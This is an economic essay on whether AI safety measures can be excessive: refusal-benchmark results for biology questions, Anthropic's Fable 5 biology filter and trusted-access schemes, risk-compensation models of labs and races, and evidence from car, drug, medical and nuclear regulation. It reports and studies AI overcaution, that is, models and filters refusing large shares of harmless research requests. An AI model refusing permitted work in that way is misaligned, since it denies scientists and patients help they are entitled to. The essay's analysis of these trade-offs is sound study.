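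| Benchmark | Harmless requests | Refusal rate on harmless requests | Risky requests | Refusal rate on risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 47 | 0–91.5% | 47 (dual-use version) | 0–100% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 | 7–74% | 46 | 1–62% |
| BioTIER | 144 | 0–24% | 398 | 6–96% |

The refusal rates depend heavily on what the experts chose to ask. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench but 21 percent of those in BioTIER. The RefusalBench prompts are requests for detailed laboratory designs, while BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly shorter and more conceptual.

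None of these rates can replace the 0.5 percent in the example, because ordinary users seldom ask for protein designs. The benchmarks are also too small to measure a rate that low. If a filter went from blocking 0.5 percent of harmless requests to 2 percent, it would block 150,000 more of the 10 million, but the same change would add only about two refusals on a test with 144 harmless questions.

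### Badly aimed or too strict?

Some models could refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more risky ones, which makes their over-refusal a misallocation. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33 percent of the harmless prompts and all of the dual-use ones. Two other models did worse on both counts: Kimi K2.6 refused 92 percent of the harmless prompts and 95 percent of the dual-use ones, and GPT-5.5 refused 58 and 88 percent.

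Companies have quickly made their models better at refusing risky questions while still answering harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of BioTIER's risky questions from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, or by about 111 questions. The number of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about three. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5 percent of the risky questions and answered 79 percent of the harmless ones. Its successor, Opus 4.8, refused almost as many risky questions (94.9 percent) and answered at least 86 percent of the harmless ones.

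The best evidence of excess comes from the step before that, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, when the refusal rate on RefusalBench's harmless prompts rose from 33 to 77 percent. The rate on dual-use prompts was already 100 percent, so it could not rise. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression rather than a safety improvement. The extra refusals might still have protected against disguised requests, which RefusalBench doesn't test. In BioTIER, Opus 4.7 refused 1.4 percentage points more of the risky questions than Opus 4.6 did, so the extra refusals may have added a little safety.

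Scoring models on refusals requires a judgment about what they should refuse. Weidener and colleagues rank models by their refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus their rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranks first, refusing 82 percent of the dual-use prompts and 3 percent of the harmless ones. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research (a protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote, for example), so some of those refusals may be over-refusals too.

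The team also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful. Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused every one. The Claude models refused at least ten times as many harmless prompts as Grok, but this extra caution gave no added protection against such openly harmful requests. Any benefit from it has to come from less obvious cases.

A benchmark can therefore show that a filter is badly aimed just by comparing it with a better one. Showing that a well-aimed filter is too strict would also require an estimate of the value of stopping a dangerous request, which none of the three teams tried to make.

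### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that flagged almost every biology question. Anthropic sent flagged questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was that its newest models could beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

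AI researchers were quick to criticize the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Weidener's team, which works on AI for protein design, had described a similar frustration in May, when one company's model would answer a prompt that another's refused in the same week, on tasks the field considers routine.

Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter. The company had rewritten the filter's rules to detail which harmless uses to allow, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms and help doctors with more of their clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then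 Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The first filter was clearly stricter than necessary once a better one existed, but in June none did, and Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Fable 5's filters, including this one, together affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and users in those sessions still got an answer from Opus. A delay would have withheld Fable 5 from everyone, so releasing it with an overcautious filter was probably much better for users than waiting.

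That average doesn't show how much the harm varied among users. A programmer might never have noticed the biology filter, while a virologist could hardly use the model for work.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the narrower filter is equally safe. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement contains no figure for how many dangerous requests get through. In the earlier example, a filter that blocked 85 percent fewer harmless requests would save $85,000. If it also let five more dangerous requests through, the change would be worthwhile only if stopping each one was worth less than $17,000.

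### Trusted access

Companies can also lift the filter for people they have vetted. Anthropic announced such a scheme for biology when it launched Fable 5. A small number of researchers would get the model without its biology and chemistry filters, though its cybersecurity filters would stay on. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, which helps it detect misuse spread across many requests.

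Anthropic has since made these schemes a regular part of its products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions still go to less capable models, but teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a stronger model for cybersecurity and biology that only vetted organisations can use. Recipients of Anthropic's rare disease research grants may also qualify for exemptions from the biology filters.

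OpenAI's comparable scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Marshall and colleagues recommend three levels of access. Models would refuse almost everyone's questions about the most catastrophic topics, discuss dual-use research with verified scientists under institutional oversight, and answer all other biology questions freely.

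Vetting makes dangerous requests rarer among the people exempted from a filter, but it may have to make them much rarer to justify the exemption. Suppose a blocked question costs a vetted biologist $50 worth of work, and stopping a dangerous request is worth $10 million. Lifting the filter is then worthwhile if fewer than one in 200,000 of the questions it would have blocked is dangerous. In the earlier example, about one in 527 blocked requests is dangerous, so vetting would have to reduce that share nearly 400-fold. If a blocked question cost $5,000 worth of work, a fourfold reduction would be enough.

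Scientific credentials alone may not achieve this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that in September, Anthropic said it had stopped scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. A trained scientist can do more with a dangerous answer than an amateur can. Five cases don't show how common such misuse is, because that depends on how many scientists used Claude harmlessly and how many cases Anthropic missed. But they are a reason to check what a project is for as well as who is asking. Marshall and colleagues note that intent is harder to verify than identity, and that approved users may share their passwords.

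Trusted access also leaves out legitimate researchers who can't get through the vetting. OpenAI's scheme is only for institutions with a service agreement with the company, which excludes scientists working alone. Applying takes roughly the same effort for a large drug company as for a small laboratory, so the small laboratory, which has fewer questions to ask, spends more effort per question.

### Computing power and weaker answers

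A filter uses computing power on every request, including the ones it allows. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $50 per million that it writes. At those prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 7 cents, and 10 million such requests cost $700,000. A filter that added 1 percent to that bill would cost $7,000, much less than the $100,000 of withheld answers in the example. A filter that added 10 percent would cost $70,000 and raise the average cost of stopping a dangerous request from about $1,050 to $1,790.

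Passing a request to a weaker model costs the user less than refusing it. If the weaker model's answer is worth $1.50 instead of $2, the user loses 50 cents on each harmless request the filter catches. Ignoring computing costs, the average cost of catching a dangerous request falls from $1,050 to about $260. The benefit of catching one also shrinks, because a dangerous user gets the weaker model's help too.

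The difference in quality can be large in research biology. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred hypotheses from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, to those from Opus models about 80 percent of the time. The company also says its protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5, though that is not a comparison with Opus.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from Mythos and Opus models, but outside scientists could not get the same help at first. The paper says that the company's most capable model was still blocking life science research tasks. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but a biologist who took one could still have had their most important questions passed to a weaker model.

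### Do users simply switch models?

If one model refuses a scientist's request, the scientist can often take it to another. Eleven of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused fewer than 4 percent of the harmless prompts. Switching reduces the loss from a refusal, but it takes time and the other model may be worse. A scientist with confidential data may also be unable to switch because only one supplier is approved to handle it.

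Dangerous users can switch to another model too. BioTIER tested 52 models, and the least guarded answered 95 percent of the risky questions, although the paper did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful. Suppose that nine-tenths of all blocked users, harmless and dangerous, get what they want elsewhere, and that switching costs a harmless user 20 cents. The average loss per harmless request falls from $2 to 38 cents, but the filter now prevents only a tenth of the harm. To pay for itself, it has to block dangerous requests that would each do about $2,000 of harm, compared with $1,050 when nobody can switch. Easy switching therefore weakens the case for a filter, even though it reduces the loss to harmless users.

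The case for filtering is stronger when the filtered model is much better than its rivals, because a dangerous user who switches then gets less help. Anthropic makes this argument about Fable 5, which it says could give malicious actors capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Such a lead may be brief. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by four months. A filter that is justified when a model is new could be too strict a year later, when models with weaker safeguards can give the same help.

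None of the three benchmarks tracks users after a refusal, so they can't show how many switch, wait or give up. The company's own sales are an imperfect guide, because they reflect the revenue lost when a biologist cancels a subscription but not the loss to a patient who was never a customer but would have benefited from the research. The company therefore has too little reason to avoid over-refusals, just as it has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Publicity may also push it towards refusing too much, because a biological attack linked to its model would make headlines and a treatment that arrives a month late would not.

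### Lost and postponed research

Marshall and colleagues leave the question of what over-refusal costs scientists in practice to future work. Refusal rates are a poor measure of this cost, partly because one refusal can stop a whole project. If an AI agent has to complete 20 steps and a filter has a 5 percent chance of blocking each one, the agent will finish only 36 percent of its projects. Counting blocked requests also misses scientists who expect a refusal and never ask.

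Some of the research lost to refusals could be valuable. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A toxicology filter could easily block similar work today. If a filter delayed by one week a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 190 more people would die. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $1.9 billion. The filter could offset that loss by stopping 190 requests that would each have caused $10 million in harm.

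However, a refusal that delays a scientist will rarely delay a drug by as long. Anthropic points out that much of the time between an idea and an approved drug goes to policy and operational bottlenecks, which a better AI model would not remove. A laboratory that loses a week on protein design may also have other work to do in the meantime.

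## Can safety work increase risk?

An overcautious filter still prevents some harm, but other safety work might leave people in more danger than before. Such work would be excessive even if it were free. The usual explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safeguard has made each one less dangerous. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 is a mild example, because the model's biology filter made each conversation safer but also let the company release a more capable model sooner.

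### What happened with cars

If a seat belt halves the chance that a crash kills the driver, drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) reported signs that US drivers had taken more risks since safety regulation began in the 1960s. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman recalls finding that the 1966 rules on belts and other devices made accidents more frequent but less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) instead describes the claim as fewer deaths inside cars offset by more deaths outside them. Peltzman now calls his 1975 work primitive, but still expects any regulation to provoke some offsetting behaviour.

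Most later estimates of the offset are smaller. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found an offset much smaller than the direct benefit of the devices. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) found a large offset, but the estimate is imprecise.

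Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make drivers more reckless, these laws should increase pedestrian and cyclist deaths. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for this. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths outside vehicles rose in only a few estimates, mainly some of those that gave populous states more weight.

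The best modern evidence for a complete offset is weak. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. It suggests that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster. But only 32 of the 646 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied every registered car in Texas and found that AI systems that brake automatically or warn the driver cut accidents by 11 to 14 percent, including the effect of any change in how people drove.

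Racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a study of NASCAR, the US stock-car series, which found that a head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries but increased the number of accidents per race. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this is because going slightly faster can win a race, so fear of a crash holds racing drivers far below the speed they would otherwise choose, while a commuter gains very little from driving recklessly. AI companies competing to be first may be more like racing drivers than commuters.

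### When a single lab is holding back

The essay also models a single AI lab. Outsiders do safety work, S, and the lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S). The lab values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the new AI, and values extinction at zero. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. When S is above k, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises. More safety work would let the lab deploy a more capable system at the same risk, but the lab increases capability so much that the risk rises.

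In practice, a lab can use only a limited amount of capability. The table assumes that k is 1 and that the lab gains nothing from capability above 3. Society gains as much from AI as the lab does, but it values life without AI at 3 because it counts people whom the lab ignores.

| Safety work | Capability deployed | Chance of survival | Expected value to the lab | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
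| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 2.75 | 4.12 |
| 16 | 3 | 83% | 3.32 | 4.97 |

Safety work can raise risk without being harmful. The lab gains in every row because it gets more capability in return. Similarly, making aeroplanes safer than the first prototypes led more people to fly, and so more to die in crashes, but few people would want to go back. Society loses when safety work rises from 1 to 2 only because the lab ignores most of what a catastrophe would destroy. Even then, cutting safety work may be the wrong response, since society would gain far more if it rose to 8.

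One commenter replied that labs were not holding back much, so safety work could not weaken their restraint much. The essay largely agrees, but predicts that labs will hold back more as AI becomes more valuable and more dangerous. This may already be happening, since Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

### Two states in a race

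Rivals can compensate in ways that hurt them both. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both may learn more over time, and a state that fully masters the technology can win without danger. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between them.

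The last column gives the overall risks found by solving the model for one of the paper's examples, in which e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead.

| Chance of disaster when a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy their most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
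| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 6% |

Reducing the technology's risk from 22 to 16 percent more than quadruples the overall risk of disaster, because both states stop waiting. Both end up worse off, unlike the lab in the previous example. The table shows the safest stable outcome at each level. At 22 percent, a riskier stable outcome is also possible, but even that one has only a 10 percent chance of disaster.

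In this model, a safety improvement does harm when it is large enough to end the states' restraint but too small to make up for losing that restraint. Once both states deploy at full power, every further improvement helps. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to reduce the danger between them than between mild rivals.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, which major militaries had held back partly because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety could persuade governments to deploy these weapons while they were still substantially dangerous. Researchers might therefore do better to share their results only once they have made a weapon much safer, or to work on a weaker version that states could choose instead.

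### Cheaper computing power for a careful company

Helping the more careful company in a race can also backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider a government or cloud provider that can lower the price of computing power for competing AI companies. Each company divides its computing power between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. A company's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to

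X_s^α p^(−θ),

where X_s is its computing power for safety and p is its performance. Performance grows in proportion to X_p^β, where X_p is the computing power spent on it. If θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1. Doubling the computing power used for both safety and performance lowers the odds to 6.4 to 1, so the risk rises from 10 to 14 percent. When the companies are identical, lowering the price for all of them reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

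A discount for one company makes it a stronger competitor, and its rival may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues call a company safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Helping a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often lowers overall safety. Helping the more safety-conscious company is reliably better than helping its rival only if their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A very large discount can make disaster unlikely whichever company receives it, because the others can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety.

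These results are patterns in numerical solutions, not proofs. They also assume that the recipient can use the computing power for anything. A grant restricted to safety research would be less likely to start a race, although the recipient could still move its own money from safety to performance.

### Weak rules for the wrong company

A rule can lower safety even without a race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field, such as medicine. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. If a regulator requires only the specialist to meet a minimum safety level, the developer can do less safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

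In the paper's simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table assumes the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
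| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule that applies only to the specialist raises total safety spending by 92 percent but makes the product slightly less safe. One company now does all the safety work, which two could do for less money.

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect and can lower safety by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety. The harmful range is just below the level companies already achieve, and a regulator might set a rule there to avoid disrupting them. Rules for both companies can avoid the problem. In the last row, both companies also earn more than they would without any rule, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

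The result depends on the developer's confidence that the specialist will fill the gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes competing specialists and a different cost of safety, and weak rules do not backfire in its model. A developer that serves many fields may also have less to gain from neglecting safety, although Laufer and colleagues give an example with three specialists where safety still falls in two of the three fields.

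### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Critics of safety research often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method makes models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The method also made chatbots easier to sell. The essay doesn't estimate the size of either effect, which depends on how soon companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful.

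In Gan's takeoff scenario, a month's delay at the start lowers a 5 percent risk of catastrophe by 0.41 percentage points. A safety method that brought AI forward by a month would therefore have to remove about 8 percent of the risk just to keep it from rising. The method could remove less and still be worthwhile, because people would get AI's benefits a month sooner.

More useful systems can also be safer. A chatbot that understands what people want is less likely to harm them by mistake, and Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that wasn't safe. Companies have their own reasons to pay for this kind of safety. Public money for the same work might mostly replace what companies would have spent anyway, which would be wasteful but would not increase risk.

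### Safety scores that track capability

Companies may also take more risk because they overestimate how safe their models are. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated closely with capability and with training computing power. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposes limiting the term "safety research" to goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability.

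A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still be useful, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Some newer benchmarks also seem to measure something other than capability. On RefusalBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless requests than its predecessor.

The harm comes when a lab trusts a misleading score. Suppose the lab in the earlier example has safety work of 2 but believes it has 4. It deploys a capability of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 22 percent and leaves the lab itself worse off than if it had deployed nothing.

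### How often is the offset complete?

Evidence from ordinary driving suggests that a complete offset is unusual. In Gan's race model, the labs' response to a fivefold increase in the safety share cancelled only about a quarter of the protection. Compensation also takes time. A company can't build a more capable model on the day a safety paper appears, so risk is lower in the meantime.

Some safety work is less likely to lead to risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends improving the safety of systems that companies will release anyway, rather than the more dangerous ones they are holding back. Tests that reveal a danger can make a company more cautious. Governments could also combine safety work with a limit on capability. If the lab in the earlier example could not deploy capability above 1, raising safety work from 2 to 4 would increase the chance of survival from 61 to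 78 percent, instead of reducing it to 47 percent.

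## How was excessive safety spending found in other industries?

Economists could measure how drivers respond to seat belts because crashes are common and police record them. Economists have used similar data to look for excessive safety spending in environmental regulation, medicine and nuclear power.

### Cost per year of life saved

The simplest method is to divide the cost of a safety measure by the years of life it saves. Tammy Tengs and colleagues did this for 587 US measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

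If a life is worth $10 million and has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. The median toxin control cost 11 times that per year of life saved, even before adjusting for inflation since 1995, so on these figures paying for it would be overinvestment.

Tengs and John Graham then used national data on 185 measures to estimate how many years of life the same money could save if it went to the most cost-effective measures first. According to Tengs's summary for the think tank NCPA, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, but the same money could have saved 1,230,000. For example, controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from emission control to screening would have paid to test the one-fifth of black newborns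 whom doctors were missing, saving another 192 years of life.

This is evidence of misallocation, but it doesn't show that total spending was too high. The 185 measures cost an average of only $36,000 per year of life saved. Over half of the extra lives came from medicine, where many people weren't getting inexpensive care.

Much of the apparent waste may also never have happened. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that 90 of the 185 measures were toxin controls and the EPA had implemented only 11 of them. The agency had rejected or never proposed most of the others, often because they cost too much. The most expensive measure in the larger study, at $99 billion per year of life saved, would have controlled chloroform from paper mills, and no agency ever proposed it.

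Tengs said that the reallocation study assumed only 20 measures were not implemented at all. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 controls that the EPA never imposed as though companies were already paying for them. Since that money was not being spent, reallocating it could not save any lives.

Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stood by the finding that reallocation would save more lives, saying that experts believed some companies had adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, notes that Tengs still didn't give the assumed rates for individual rules. Few companies would voluntarily spend millions of dollars for each year of life saved, so the estimated gain from reallocation is probably too high, though nobody can say by how much without those rates. The case for more sickle cell screening doesn't depend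 on those rates.

Heinzerling also objects that the studies count only human lives, although many toxin controls protect wildlife too, and that they discount future lives. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, a year of life saved 30 years from now counts for less than a quarter of one saved today. This makes preventing a cancer that takes 30 years to develop look more than four times as expensive.

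### The 1962 drug law

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of this law in 1973. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) reports that the number of new drugs fell to 16 a year, compared with the 41 that Peltzman predicted without the law. He based that prediction on the relationship between demand for medicine and the number of new drugs before 1962.

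Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* explains how Peltzman tested whether the 25 drugs lost each year were useless, in which case losing them would have done no harm. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors gained experience with it. Peltzman found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later, so there was little waste for the law to prevent.

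Peltzman valued the reduction in wasted spending at about $100 million a year. But patients lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson argued that sales don't show a drug's medical value, because doctors often prescribe badly. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall in new drugs. Companies might also have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors wary of new drugs, and better science might have made testing more expensive.

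Most of these explanations should have applied to British companies too, but Mulligan notes that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by 54 percent relative to Britain. This suggests that the law, or something else specific to the United States, caused much of the decline.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs in Britain and the United States and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost from side effects. His comparison persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US drugs, more than Peltzman's totals had. The agency had told the Senate that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective", but a drug it had not approved was unlikely to meet that description. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974, the head of its drug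 bureau retracted the earlier denials.

Seidman's account also suggests why a regulator might be too cautious. The FDA's commissioner said Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals, but he couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug. People harmed by an approved drug can testify, but those who would have benefited from a drug that wasn't approved usually don't know it.

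Peltzman judged the law as a whole, so his result doesn't show how strict the best law would be. Later reforms provide evidence about smaller changes. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to meet targets for faster reviews. Mulligan cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found that this significantly benefited patients and drug developers with minimal loss of safety.

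### How much evidence should a drug need?

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. By convention, a trial's threshold gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whether the disease is mild or deadly.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the threshold that minimises the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It finds that the usual standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient for prostate cancer drugs. Under the calculated thresholds, an ineffective pancreatic cancer drug would have a 23.9 to 27.8 percent chance of passing, roughly ten times its chance under the usual standard. An ineffective prostate cancer drug would have only a 1.2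 to 1.5 percent chance.

An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows how the calculation works. Let c₁ be the harm per patient from approving an ineffective drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per patient from rejecting an effective one. If half of all candidate drugs work, the regulator should approve a drug when its test statistic exceeds

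λ = d/2 − (1/d) ln(c₂/c₁),

where d is the average statistic for a drug that works, and the average for one that doesn't is zero. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold lies halfway between these averages. It falls as rejecting a good drug becomes more harmful.

Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₁, the harm of approving a bad drug, at 0.07 in every case, based on data about harm from medical treatment. They base c₂, the harm of rejecting a good drug, on how much death and disability the disease causes per patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is 0.71, about ten times c₁. The best approval threshold λ is then about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96.

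| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Best number of patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best trials for the deadliest diseases are smaller, because each extra patient in a trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. Of the 25 diseases in the paper, the standard threshold is too strict for 20 and too lenient for five.

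Assuming that half of all candidate drugs work favours approval, and a looser threshold might encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. If only one in ten pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best error rate to allow in a trial of the same size would fall from about 28 percent to about 8.5 percent. The standard 2.5 percent would be right only if about one in 50 worked. The calculation also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs. Including it would favour a stricter threshold.

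The FDA still gives a central place to the conventional error rate, which is the chance of approving an ineffective drug. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, the first approach in the agency's new guidance calibrates trials to that rate.

### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Economists measure defensive medicine by finding places where the legal pressure on doctors changed and checking whether patients became worse off. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) compares elderly heart patients in US states that limited malpractice liability with those in states that did not. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, lowered hospital spending on these patients by 5 to 9 percent without substantially increasing deaths or complications.

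Later estimates for the whole health system are smaller. In 2009, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a package of malpractice reforms would reduce national health spending by about 0.5 percent, with 0.3 percentage points coming from less use of medical services. Heart patients in hospital receive unusually intensive treatment, so there may be more to cut from their care than from the average patient's.

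*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, uses a better comparison group. Active-duty members of the US military could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Both studies suggest that the last few percent of spending bought little safety. They don't show that society would be better off without malpractice law, which may still deter serious negligence.

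### Nuclear power and what replaced it

Excessive safety spending is harder to identify in nuclear power, because safety rules, construction methods and management all changed at the same time. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the rising cost of building US plants. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explain only part of that increase.

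The split is uncertain because a rule can also raise costs indirectly. If a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, workers may have to wait for new drawings or redo finished work, and the lost time may appear in the accounts as poor productivity. Even a precise figure for the cost of the rules would not show that they were excessive, because that also depends on the accidents they prevented.

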